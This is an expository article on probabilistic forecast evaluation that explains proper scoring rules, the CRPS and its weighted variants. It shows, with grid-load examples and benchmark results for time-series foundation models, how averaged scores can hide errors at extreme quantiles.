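# Evaluating the tail of a probabilistic forecast: why averaged scores can hide failures at extreme quantiles

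## Probabilistic forecasts, quantiles and proper scores

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity not yet observed, such as tomorrow's rainfall or next quarter's inflation. A point forecast gives only a single value. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe the spread of probabilistic forecasting through meteorology, central banking and financial risk management. Once the outcome is known, analysts grade the forecast with a score, a number that measures how badly the distribution fits the outcome. They rank competing models by their average score over many cases. A good average does not by itself show that a model handles rare, extreme outcomes well, even though those are often the outcomes people most need forecast.

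### Distributions, quantiles and ensembles

Suppose a grid operator's model forecasts tomorrow's peak electricity load as a normal distribution with a mean of 50 gigawatts (GW) and a standard deviation of 4 GW. The cumulative distribution function, F(x), gives the probability that the load will be at or below x. Here F(50) is 0.5 and F(55) is about 0.89.

The quantile at level α, written F⁻¹(α), is the smallest value x for which F(x) reaches α. The operator's 50% quantile (the median) is 50 GW, the 90% quantile is 55.1 GW and the 99% quantile is 59.3 GW. The 99% quantile is an extreme quantile, because the load has only a 1% chance of exceeding it. A day when the load exceeds it is called an exceedance. If the forecasts are right, the operator should see three or four exceedances a year, so evidence about the tail builds up slowly.

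The tail of the distribution is the range of rare, extreme outcomes, and the body is everything else. No natural boundary separates them, so an analyst has to choose one, such as the 99% quantile or a fixed load at which the grid comes under strain.

Many models represent F by an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes, instead of a formula. Weather centres, for instance, perturb their best estimate of the current atmosphere and run a numerical model forward from each version. If an ensemble for the load has three equally weighted members, at 48, 50 and 55 GW, its distribution function rises in steps of one third at those values. Ensembles are coarse in the tail. With 50 equally weighted members, every quantile above the 98% level equals the largest member.

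### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast F when the outcome is y, so lower is better. (Some authors reverse the sign and speak of rewards, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.) Write S(F, G) for the expected penalty when the forecaster issues F and outcomes really follow the distribution G. The rule is proper if

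S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes G cannot expect to gain by reporting anything else. Under a strictly proper score, any other report has a worse expected score.

The oldest example applies to events that either happen or do not. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is

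BS = (p − o)².

A forecast of 10% for a load above 55.1 GW scores 0.81 if the load exceeds that level and 0.01 if it does not. The score is strictly proper. If the forecast probability is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q.

A small change can make a proper score improper. If the squared error is replaced with the absolute error |p − o|, the expected penalty becomes q + p(1 − 2q). When the true probability q is below one half, this penalty is smallest at p = 0, so a forecaster scores best by declaring every rare event impossible.

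In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea of proper scoring to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not game. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in 1956.

For a continuous quantity with forecast density f, the logarithmic score is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y).

The logarithmic score is strictly proper. It is also local, because it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. They reply that atmospheric scientists have wanted a score that gives credit for probability placed near the outcome, even if not exactly on it. The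 logarithmic score is also harder to apply to an ensemble, which has no density. An analyst must first smooth the ensemble or fit a curve to it, and that choice can affect the score considerably where members are sparse.

The pinball loss, or quantile loss, grades a single quantile forecast. For a forecast q of the quantile at level α,

PL_α(q, y) = α(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y ≤ q.

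At the 99% level, the pinball loss penalizes each gigawatt of under-forecast 99 times as heavily as a gigawatt of over-forecast. Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, derive this asymmetry from a decision about flood protection, and the argument also applies to the grid. Suppose the operator pays c for each gigawatt of capacity booked and loses l for each gigawatt by which the load exceeds the booking. Setting the derivative of the expected total bill to zero shows that the cheapest booking is the quantile at level 1 − c/l. If a gigawatt of shortfall costs 100 times as much as a gigawatt of capacity, the operator should book the 99% quantile. Subtracting the cost of a perfectly judged booking from the bill and rescaling gives the pinball loss at that level.

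The pinball loss at a single level is a proper score for a whole distribution, but not a strictly proper one. Two forecasts with the same 99% quantile receive the same pinball loss at that level, however much they differ above and below it.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the entire distribution. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call it the most commonly used score for real-valued outcomes, and it also serves as a training objective, as in *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026). Its usual definition is an integral over thresholds:

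CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold the integrand is the Brier score for the event "the load is at or below x". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds.

The second form is an integral over quantile levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ PL_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα.

The third uses two independent draws, X and X′, from the forecast distribution:

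CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

A short calculation connects the three forms. The distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds between them, so averaging over draws gives E|X − y| as the integral of F(x) below the outcome plus the integral of 1 − F(x) above it. Likewise, ½ E|X − X′| is the integral of F(x)(1 − F(x)) over all thresholds. Subtracting leaves F(x)² below the outcome and (1 − F(x))² above it, which is the threshold form. The quantile form comes from writing F(x)² as the integral of 2α from 0 to F(x) and integrating over thresholds before levels. Each quantile below the outcome then contributes 2α(y − F⁻¹(α)), twice its pinball loss, and the same step works above the outcome. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) puts this in general terms, with one double integral that yields either form depending on the order of integration.

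As a check, suppose the three ensemble members are 48, 50 and 55 GW and the load turns out to be 52 GW.

- **Expected distances.** The members miss the outcome by 4, 2 and 3 GW, an average of 3. The three pairs of members lie 2, 7 and 5 GW apart. Counting each pair in both orders gives 28, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives 1.56. The CRPS is 3 − 1.56 = 1.44 GW.
- **Thresholds.** Between 48 and 50 the forecast probability is 1/3 and should be 0, which contributes 2 × 1/9. Between 50 and 52 it is 2/3 and should be 0, which contributes 2 × 4/9. Between 52 and 55 it is 2/3 and should be 1, which contributes 3 × 1/9. The total is 13/9, or 1.44.
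- **Quantile levels.** The integrated pinball losses are 2/9 for the lowest third of levels, 3/9 for the middle third and 1/6 for the highest. They sum to 13/18, and doubling gives 13/9 again.

The factor of two matters when checking a calculation, because Arnold and colleagues omit it from the quantile form, as do Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) in *Verification*. Omitting it does not change the rankings. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also give a "fair" variant for small ensembles, which divides the sum of member distances by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K², where K is the number of members. Scores from very small ensembles depend heavily on which convention is used. In the example, the fair variant lowers the score from 1.44 to 0.67.

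The result is in gigawatts, the same unit as the load. With a single member, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error, so analysts can compare point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts on one scale. Spreading the members out does not generally improve the score, even though it makes the subtracted second term larger. For example, an ensemble at 38, 50 and 65 GW would have scored 3.67 GW on the same day. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best to put every member at the median.

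If outcomes follow G, issuing F instead of G raises the expected CRPS by exactly

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

This is the Brier identity applied at every threshold, and it explains why the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. It also shows that the score measures error as a squared gap between probabilities, accumulated over the whole range of the outcome. The European weather centre ECMWF, in its 2025 *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, calls the score a great summary of average performance but warns that it gives no information about any particular threshold. A poor value may come from bias, too much or too little spread, or an occasional ensemble member that is wildly wrong. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, plot the contributions by threshold or quantile level to locate a model's weaknesses,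 and weight them when one region matters more than others.

### Calibration, sharpness and the PIT

Forecasters also check the calibration and sharpness of distributions without scoring them. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, so loads should exceed the 90% quantile on about 10% of days. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it does not depend on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

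The standard tool for checking calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), the value F(y) of the forecast distribution function at the outcome. If the operator's model gives the normal distribution above and the load reaches 55.1 GW, the PIT value is 0.9. When every forecast matches the true distribution, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram often indicates distributions that are too narrow, a hump distributions that are too wide, and a slope bias. For ensembles, analysts plot the rank of the outcome among the members and interpret the shapes the same way. Histograms usually have 10 or 20 bars. Even with 20, the last bar pools everything above the 95% quantile, so a badly placed 99% quantile can go unnoticed. This is one reason to check tail calibration separately.

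A flat PIT histogram is weaker evidence than it appears. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days, each day drawing a signal μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. All four forecasters they compared produced nearly flat PIT histograms.

| Forecaster | Distribution issued | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval | Mean CRPS | Mean log score |
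|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal, mean μ, variance 1 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | At random: mean μ + ½ or μ − ½ with variance 1, or mean μ with variance 1.69 | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of the ideal forecast and a copy shifted one unit up or down at random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | Normal, mean 0, variance 2, every day | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

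The climatological forecaster ignores the signal and issues the long-run distribution every day, yet its 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. An operator who used the historical distribution of peak loads every day of the year would be calibrated in the same sense, but would learn nothing specific to tomorrow. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the same point about events, whose long-run frequency is always a reliable forecast but hardly an informative one.

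Proper scores separate the four because they respond to both qualities. Arnold and colleagues split the mean CRPS into miscalibration, minus discrimination (the ability to tell one situation from another), plus the uncertainty inherent in the outcomes. A forecaster who always issues the observed long-run distribution has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so their mean CRPS equals the uncertainty term.

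In the table, the CRPS and the logarithmic score rank the forecasters in the same order, but with less data the rankings may differ. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen compared four fitted distributions on 1,000 cases simulated from a normal distribution. Of the four, a log-normal distribution had the best CRPS, while the normal had the best logarithmic score. With a million cases, the normal was best on both scores.

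Propriety guarantees that, in the long run, no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution, but it does not determine how imperfect forecasts rank against each other. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank such forecasts differently even with unlimited data. For example, the Brier scores for a load above 50 GW and above 59 GW are both proper, yet one model can beat another at 50 GW but do worse at 59 GW.

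## The case for a single averaged score, and what it does to tail errors

Most forecasters rank models by the average of one strictly proper score, usually the CRPS, and they have good reasons to. But an error in the tail of a forecast adds very little to the average, so a model with a serious tail error can still rank first.

### The case for the average

The main argument for a single averaged score is propriety, which means that no forecast can beat the true distribution in expectation. A similar guarantee covers forecasters who have only partial information but use it correctly. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) compares two such forecasters, one of whom has all of the other's information and more. Under a strictly proper score, the better-informed forecaster has the better expected score whenever the extra information changes the forecast.

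*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five forecasters in a simulation. Three issue ideal forecasts based on increasing amounts of information, and their mean CRPS falls from 1.374 to 0.949 to 0.495. The other two have the same information as the best of these three but distort it, one towards pessimism (0.576) and one towards optimism (1.001). The CRPS and the logarithmic score both rank the best-informed ideal forecaster first, while an improper score ranks the pessimist first.

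Propriety also makes the average hard to manipulate. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, warns that an analyst free to invent a scoring rule can design one that favours a particular system. An analyst who chooses which outcomes to grade after seeing the results has much the same freedom, since a favoured model will often rank first at some threshold. Fixing an unweighted CRPS in advance removes that choice.

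The mean CRPS also uses all 1,000 days of data. Over that period, the grid operator expects only ten loads above a correct 99% quantile, and chance alone could easily make that six or fifteen.

Finally, a single score gives a single ranking. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), who introduced the 100-task forecasting benchmark *fev-bench*, warn that combining conflicting metrics within a task makes its objective ambiguous. ECMWF recommends the CRPS as a quick first summary, despite its warning about individual thresholds.

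### How the average dilutes a tail error

The size of the dilution follows from the gap formula for the CRPS. When outcomes follow G, issuing F instead raises the expected score by

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

The penalty depends on the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the true one. Far out in the tail, both are close to 0 or both are close to 1, so the difference is small even when the forecast is badly wrong in relative terms. If the load has a 1% chance of exceeding some level and the forecast gives 0.1%, ten times too low, the error adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected score at that threshold. A forecast of 55% where the truth is 50% adds 0.05² = 0.0025, about 31 times as much. Even a forecast of 0% for the 1% event would add only 0.0001, the same as a forecast of 51% where the truth is 50%.

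When each threshold is scored separately, the tail error is only a little harder to detect than the body error. The average difference in score from a perfect forecast reaches two standard errors after about 2,000 independent cases for the tail error and 1,600 for the body error. Adding the scores across thresholds makes the tail error much harder to detect, because small differences in the body then outweigh large relative errors in the tail.

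Suppose the true distribution of the operator's load is normal, with a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 4 GW.

- **Model A** is exactly right up to the 99% quantile, 59.3 GW, and gives no chance at all to anything higher. Its expected CRPS exceeds that of the true distribution, 2.26 GW, by 0.00007 GW.
- **Model B** has the right shape, but its mean is 0.1 GW too high. Its expected CRPS is 0.0007 GW above that of the true distribution.

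The CRPS therefore ranks A first, with an excess one-tenth of B's. But an operator who relied on A would never book more than 59.3 GW and would run short three or four times a year, whereas B's 99% quantile is off by only 0.1 GW.

The quantile form of the CRPS leads to the same conclusion. For a correct normal forecast, the quantile levels below 1% and above 99% make up 2% of all levels but contribute only 0.1% of the expected score.

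### Why the logarithmic score reverses the order

For an event with forecast probability p, the logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected cost of forecasting p is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds about 0.014 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the expected loss, while forecasting 55% when the true probability is 50% adds about 0.005. The tail error now has the larger penalty, by a factor of nearly three.

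For small errors, the logarithmic score's penalty is approximately (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)), which is the Brier penalty divided by twice the variance of the event. The denominator is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.02 when q is 1%, so the same absolute error is penalised about 25 times as heavily for the rarer event. A tenfold error is too large for the approximation, which gives 0.004 instead of 0.014. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) reports a similar reversal for forecasts of shares. A forecast that gives 2% to a category with a mean share of 10% scores better than its rival under squared error, but worse under the Kullback–Leibler loss, the counterpart of the logarithmic score.

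The two scores can also rank whole distributions differently. Du takes outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compares two forecasts centred correctly at zero, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The results for a factor of two are as follows.

| Forecast | 99% quantile | Outcomes above it | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, standard deviation 1 | 2.33 | 1% | 0.56 | 1.42 |
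| Too wide, standard deviation 2 | 4.65 | 0.0002% | 0.66 | 1.74 |
| Too narrow, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.16 | 12% | 0.61 | 2.23 |

The narrow forecast has the better CRPS, even though outcomes exceed its 99% quantile twelve times as often as they should. The 99% quantile of the wide forecast is far too high, yet that forecast has the better logarithmic score. Du cautions that the example does not show that wide or narrow forecasts generally do better under either score, but recommends always including the logarithmic score in evaluations.

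That score also has drawbacks. It needs a density, and its penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability of an event that happens approaches zero. The penalty is 6.9 nats for a forecast probability of 0.1%, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. Model A's average would become infinite the first time the load passed 59.3 GW, however well the model did on every other day. A few cases can therefore decide the comparison, though some analysts will accept an infinite penalty as right for calling a possible event impossible. Under the CRPS, each further gigawatt of load beyond 59.3 GW adds only one gigawatt to model A's score for that day.

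### Averaging over time steps, series and datasets

Benchmarks average scores over time steps and series as well as thresholds. Many now test foundation models, large models that developers pretrain on many series and apply to new ones without retraining. Such a model may forecast dozens of time steps ahead for thousands of series, and the benchmark reduces the scores for all these forecasts to one number.

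Averaging a proper score over time steps dilutes an error at any one step. Pooling a calibration check over steps is riskier, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 models on 55 dataset configurations and finds that the calibration error is 40% larger on average when measured step by step than when pooled. Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. When the model Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle roads, 29% of the observed speeds exceeded its 90% quantile, when only 10% should have, yet its overall coverage looked good.

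Scale matters when the average runs over several series, because the CRPS has the unit of the outcome. The weighted quantile loss, which *Zeus* (2026) sets out as the usual approximation to the CRPS, divides the total loss by the total size of the outcomes:

wQL_α = 2 Σ PL_α(q_t, y_t) / Σ |y_t|.

Here q_t is the forecast quantile at level α and y_t is the outcome. Suppose a dataset contains a national grid with an average load of 50 GW and a town with an average load of 0.05 GW, and each has a loss equal to 4% of its load. If the town's loss rises fivefold, to 20%, the combined loss rises only from 4.00% to 4.02% of the combined load.

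Shchur and colleagues avoid this by dividing each series' loss by the average change from one season to the next in that series' history. The town and the nation then count equally if their loads vary in proportion to their size. But a series with a calm past has a small divisor, so a sudden shock can give it a very large scaled loss.

Even for one series, the ranking of forecasts can depend on the unit. In an example from Du, two forecasts of wind speed swap ranks under the CRPS when the analyst cubes the speeds to represent wind power, if the observed speed is between 11.5 and about 11.9. In the gap formula, cubing the outcome multiplies the squared error at wind speed x by 3x², so errors at high speeds count for more and the ranking can reverse. An unweighted CRPS for power is therefore a weighted CRPS for speed, which weakens the argument that the plain average involves no choice of emphasis.

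The last step is to combine scores across datasets. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks, divides each model's CRPS by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. It then averages each model's rank over the tasks. Ranks don't reflect how badly a model fails on a task. The benchmark's headline score is now a geometric mean, under which a tenfold increase in the loss on one task raises the total by 2.4%. Shchur and colleagues also use a geometric mean and limit each task's ratio to between 0.01 and 100. These methods are sensible ways to keep a single odd dataset from skewing the result, but they also limit the influence of a catastrophic failure.

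### The quantile levels that benchmarks use

The exact CRPS, discussed so far, gives extreme quantiles little weight, but the main benchmarks for foundation models leave them out. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes how GIFT-Eval approximates the CRPS by averaging the weighted quantile loss over the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The scaled quantile loss in fev-bench uses the same levels, and the newer TIME benchmark keeps GIFT-Eval's scoring. A model's 95% or 99% quantile has no effect on any of these scores.

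Meyer and colleagues show that an averaged score can hide tail errors in their own model, t0-alpha. They trained it on five quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. When a user requests a level outside that range, the released software returns the nearest trained quantile, so a request for the 99% quantile returns the 90% quantile. Across GIFT-Eval, 10.7% of outcomes exceeded the supposed 99% quantile, and 10.9% fell below the supposed 1% quantile.

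They then tried a repair that needs no retraining, extending each tail with an exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles on that side.

| Measure on GIFT-Eval | Released version | With exponential tails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below the 1% quantile | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| Outcomes above the 99% quantile | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| Normalized quantile loss at the 1% level | 0.110 | 0.064 |
| Normalized quantile loss at the 99% level | 0.164 | 0.088 |
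| Benchmark CRPS | 0.4941 | 0.4941 |

The loss at the extreme levels fell by almost half, but the benchmark score stayed the same because the repair didn't change the forecasts at the nine graded levels. The exact CRPS would have changed, but only slightly. For a normal distribution, cutting off both tails at the 10% and 90% quantiles raises the CRPS by about 0.9%, which is still more than the 0.45% gap between the third and fourth models in the GIFT-Eval comparison by Meyer and colleagues.

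The repair also changes how t0-alpha compares with other models. On a subset of 12 tasks, the repaired model had a loss of 0.048 at the 1% level, while Chronos-2, TiRex and Toto had losses of 0.071 to 0.072. But Chronos-2 and TiRex both had a better CRPS than t0-alpha on the full benchmark.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) calls it unreliable to extrapolate from quantile levels between 0.1 and 0.9 to the 1st or 99th percentile without retraining. The results for t0-alpha are more encouraging, but good coverage averaged over many datasets does not guarantee good extreme quantiles for any particular series.

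Some calibration studies have the same limit. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine only the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles in the tail forecasting section of *Beyond Accuracy*, and recommend that future work go as far as 0.001 and 0.999.

### When an average hides a tail failure

Splitting the integral of (F − G)² in the gap formula at a chosen threshold gives a body part and a tail part, each of which is then averaged over all cases. Model A beats model B overall but loses in the tail exactly when A's tail part is larger than B's and its body part is smaller by more than that difference. This reversal requires both forecasts to be imperfect and their errors to lie in different places, because a model that issued the true distribution would score zero on both parts and could not be beaten on either. If one model is closer to the truth at every threshold, the body and the tail give the same ranking.

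"Imperfect" here includes forecasts that are correct given what the forecaster knows. One forecaster might know tomorrow's temperature and another the production schedules of large factories. Both can issue calibrated distributions for the load, but each may do better in a different region. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* cites a result by Andrew Patton on point forecasts. Two suitable scores can rank the same pair differently when a forecast comes from a misspecified model or contains estimation error, or when each forecaster has information the other lacks. Almost every practical comparison meets at least one of these conditions.

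Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a disagreement. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, identify situations in which one forecast of the mean beats another under every suitable score, even though both models may be misspecified or use different information. Empirical evidence also supports the average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* relies mainly on the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and its conclusions held when the analysis included tail quantiles.

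Adler and colleagues found that, on a set of blood glucose readings, the model with the best averaged score of the seven was also the worst calibrated. ARIMA, a classical linear model, had a weighted quantile loss of 56.3, against 56.6 for TiRex. But its average gap between forecast and observed frequencies was 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for TiRex, and its intervals were about twice as wide. A user who needed reliable intervals would have chosen the wrong model from the loss ranking. In defense of the average, the loss measures sharpness and accuracy as well as calibration, and a lead of half a percent is close to a tie.

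Waghmare and Ziegel think we have to accept that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasts differently, and they link this to the many proposed proper scores that focus on a region of interest.

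## The case for weighting the score towards extremes

An analyst who cares most about extremes can make them count for more by placing a weight inside the score. Grading only the cases in which an extreme happened would favour forecasters who exaggerate. The weighted score avoids this problem, provided the analyst fixes the weight without looking at the outcomes or the forecasts.

### Why grading only the extreme cases fails

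After a flood or a financial crash, people ask who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) warn in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this habit discredits good forecasters. If the public judges forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. They call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose an analyst multiplies a proper score S(F, y) by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If outcomes have density g, the expected weighted score is

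∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

Dividing w(y)g(y) by its integral gives another probability density. Up to a constant factor, the expected weighted score is therefore the ordinary expected score in a world where outcomes follow that new density. Because S is proper, the best forecast is the one that matches it:

f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

A forecaster scores best by shifting the true density towards the outcomes with the most weight. Grading only the outcomes above a threshold gives them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, so the best forecast puts all its probability above the threshold.

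Suppose we grade forecasts of the grid operator's load only on days when the load exceeds 55.1 GW, which happens on one day in ten. The forecast that scores best removes all probability below 55.1 GW and multiplies the true density above it by ten. On every graded day, its logarithmic score is better than that of the true distribution by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. It would receive an infinite penalty on the other nine days in ten, but we don't grade those days.

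Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean μ that varies from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows μ, the unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, and the extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Log score, all cases | Log score, outcomes above 1.64 only |
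|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but ranks first on the highest 5% of outcomes. Extreme outcomes usually combine a high μ with bad luck, which nobody can forecast. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. If the outcome were more predictable, with μ accounting for most of its variation, the perfect forecaster would rank first even on the extreme cases.

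*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* finds the same problem in forecasts of how long a product lasts. If the analyst grades only the 21% of products that fail within four months, the pessimist's CRPS is 0.237 and the best-informed ideal forecaster's is 0.315. Lerch and colleagues also cite work by Denrell and Fang on real forecasters, the economists in the Wall Street Journal's survey, in which accuracy on extreme outcomes correlated negatively with accuracy overall.

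By contrast, an analyst can safely select cases by the forecast, for example by looking only at days when a model gave a high chance of an extreme, because a correct forecast is still correct on those days.

### Putting the weight inside the score

Gneiting and Ranjan proposed weighting the thresholds of the CRPS instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

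where w(x) is a fixed, non-negative weight on the threshold x. Each threshold still contributes a Brier score, which is proper, and any sum of proper scores with non-negative weights is proper too. Every case counts, including the ones in which nothing extreme happens.

If outcomes follow G, issuing F instead raises the expected score by

∫ w(x) (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

This is the gap formula for the CRPS with a weight on each threshold. In the earlier comparison, model A assigned zero probability to loads above the 99% quantile of 59.3 GW, and model B's mean was 0.1 GW too high. The plain CRPS ranked A above B, but counting only thresholds above 59.3 GW reverses the ranking. A's excess is still 0.00007 GW, while B's falls to about 0.0000004 GW, which makes A's nearly 200 times as large.

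Gneiting and Ranjan also weighted the quantile form of the CRPS:

qwCRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ v(α) PL_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα.

Here v(α) is a fixed weight on the quantile level α, and the score is proper because each pinball loss is proper. A threshold weight suits a user with a physical limit, such as the load at which a grid comes under strain, while a quantile weight suits a user with a target probability, such as a bank that must estimate the 99% quantile of its losses.

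In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS for values above 1.64 restores the correct order: the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. They also applied this score to forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. They compared an autoregressive model (AR), which predicts a series from its own past, with a vector version (VAR) that models four economic series jointly. They tested each model with fixed coefficients and volatility, and with coefficients and volatility that change over time. These are the results for the current quarter, with growth and inflation in percent per quarter.

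| Model | Growth: CRPS | Growth: CRPS, outcomes below 0.1 only | Growth: twCRPS below 0.1 | Inflation: CRPS | Inflation: CRPS, outcomes above 0.98 only | Inflation: twCRPS above 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| AR, time-varying | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| VAR, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
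| VAR, time-varying | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

Restricting the CRPS to extreme quarters, about 10% of the data, ranks a fixed model first for both series. It also makes all four models look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible. Like the plain CRPS, the threshold-weighted CRPS ranks the time-varying AR model first. The weighting matters more four quarters ahead, where the fixed VAR model ties with the time-varying AR model on low growth, at 0.062, although its plain CRPS is much worse (0.402 against 0.329).

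The choice of threshold can also change which forecaster scores better. In the product-lifetime simulation, where lower scores are better, an optimistic forecaster with good information scores 0.380 when only the first six months count, compared with 0.440 for an ideal forecaster with less information. Over twelve months, the optimistic forecaster does worse, scoring 0.943 compared with 0.920.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS as a clipped CRPS

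For the upper tail, the weight is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it. The threshold-weighted CRPS then equals the ordinary CRPS after clipping both the forecast and the outcome, which means replacing every value below r with r.

After clipping, neither the forecast nor the outcome can be at or below a threshold x that is less than r, so the forecast probability and the indicator are both 0 at x and the threshold contributes nothing. Clipping changes neither of them at thresholds of r or above, so those contributions stay the same. The total is therefore the integral from r upwards.

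Suppose an ensemble forecast of load has members at 48, 50 and 55 GW, and the operator cares about loads above 53 GW. Clipping changes the members to 53, 53 and 55 GW.

- **The load is 52 GW.** The clipped outcome is 53. The members miss it by 0, 0 and 2 GW, an average of 0.67, and half the average distance between members is 0.44. The score is 0.22 GW. The integral gives the same answer, because between 53 and 55 the forecast probability is 2/3 and should be 1, which contributes 2 × 1/9.
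- **The load is 57 GW.** The members miss by 4, 4 and 2 GW, an average of 3.33, so the score is 2.89 GW. The integral gives 2 × 4/9 between 53 and 55, plus 2 × 1 between 55 and 57.

The 0.22 GW is a penalty for a false alarm, since one member was above 53 GW and the load was not. Grading only the extreme days would have left out this penalty. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, rely on the same property when they score weather forecasts beyond local records. They caution that a smaller score at a higher threshold does not mean a better forecast, because raising the threshold can only lower the score. Comparisons need a reference model scored at the same threshold.

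### Weighted versions of the logarithmic score

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two weighted logarithmic scores in 2011. For the region above r, let P be the forecast probability of exceeding r and f the forecast density.

- **Conditional likelihood:** the score is −log(f(y)/P) if y exceeds r, and 0 otherwise.
- **Censored likelihood:** the score is −log f(y) if y exceeds r, and −log(1 − P) otherwise.

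Both scores are proper, but the conditional score depends only on the shape of the tail, not on how much probability it contains. Suppose a forecast has the right shape above 55.1 GW but gives a 30% chance of exceeding that level when the true chance is 10%. It gets the same conditional score as the true distribution, but its censored score is worse by 0.12 nats a day.

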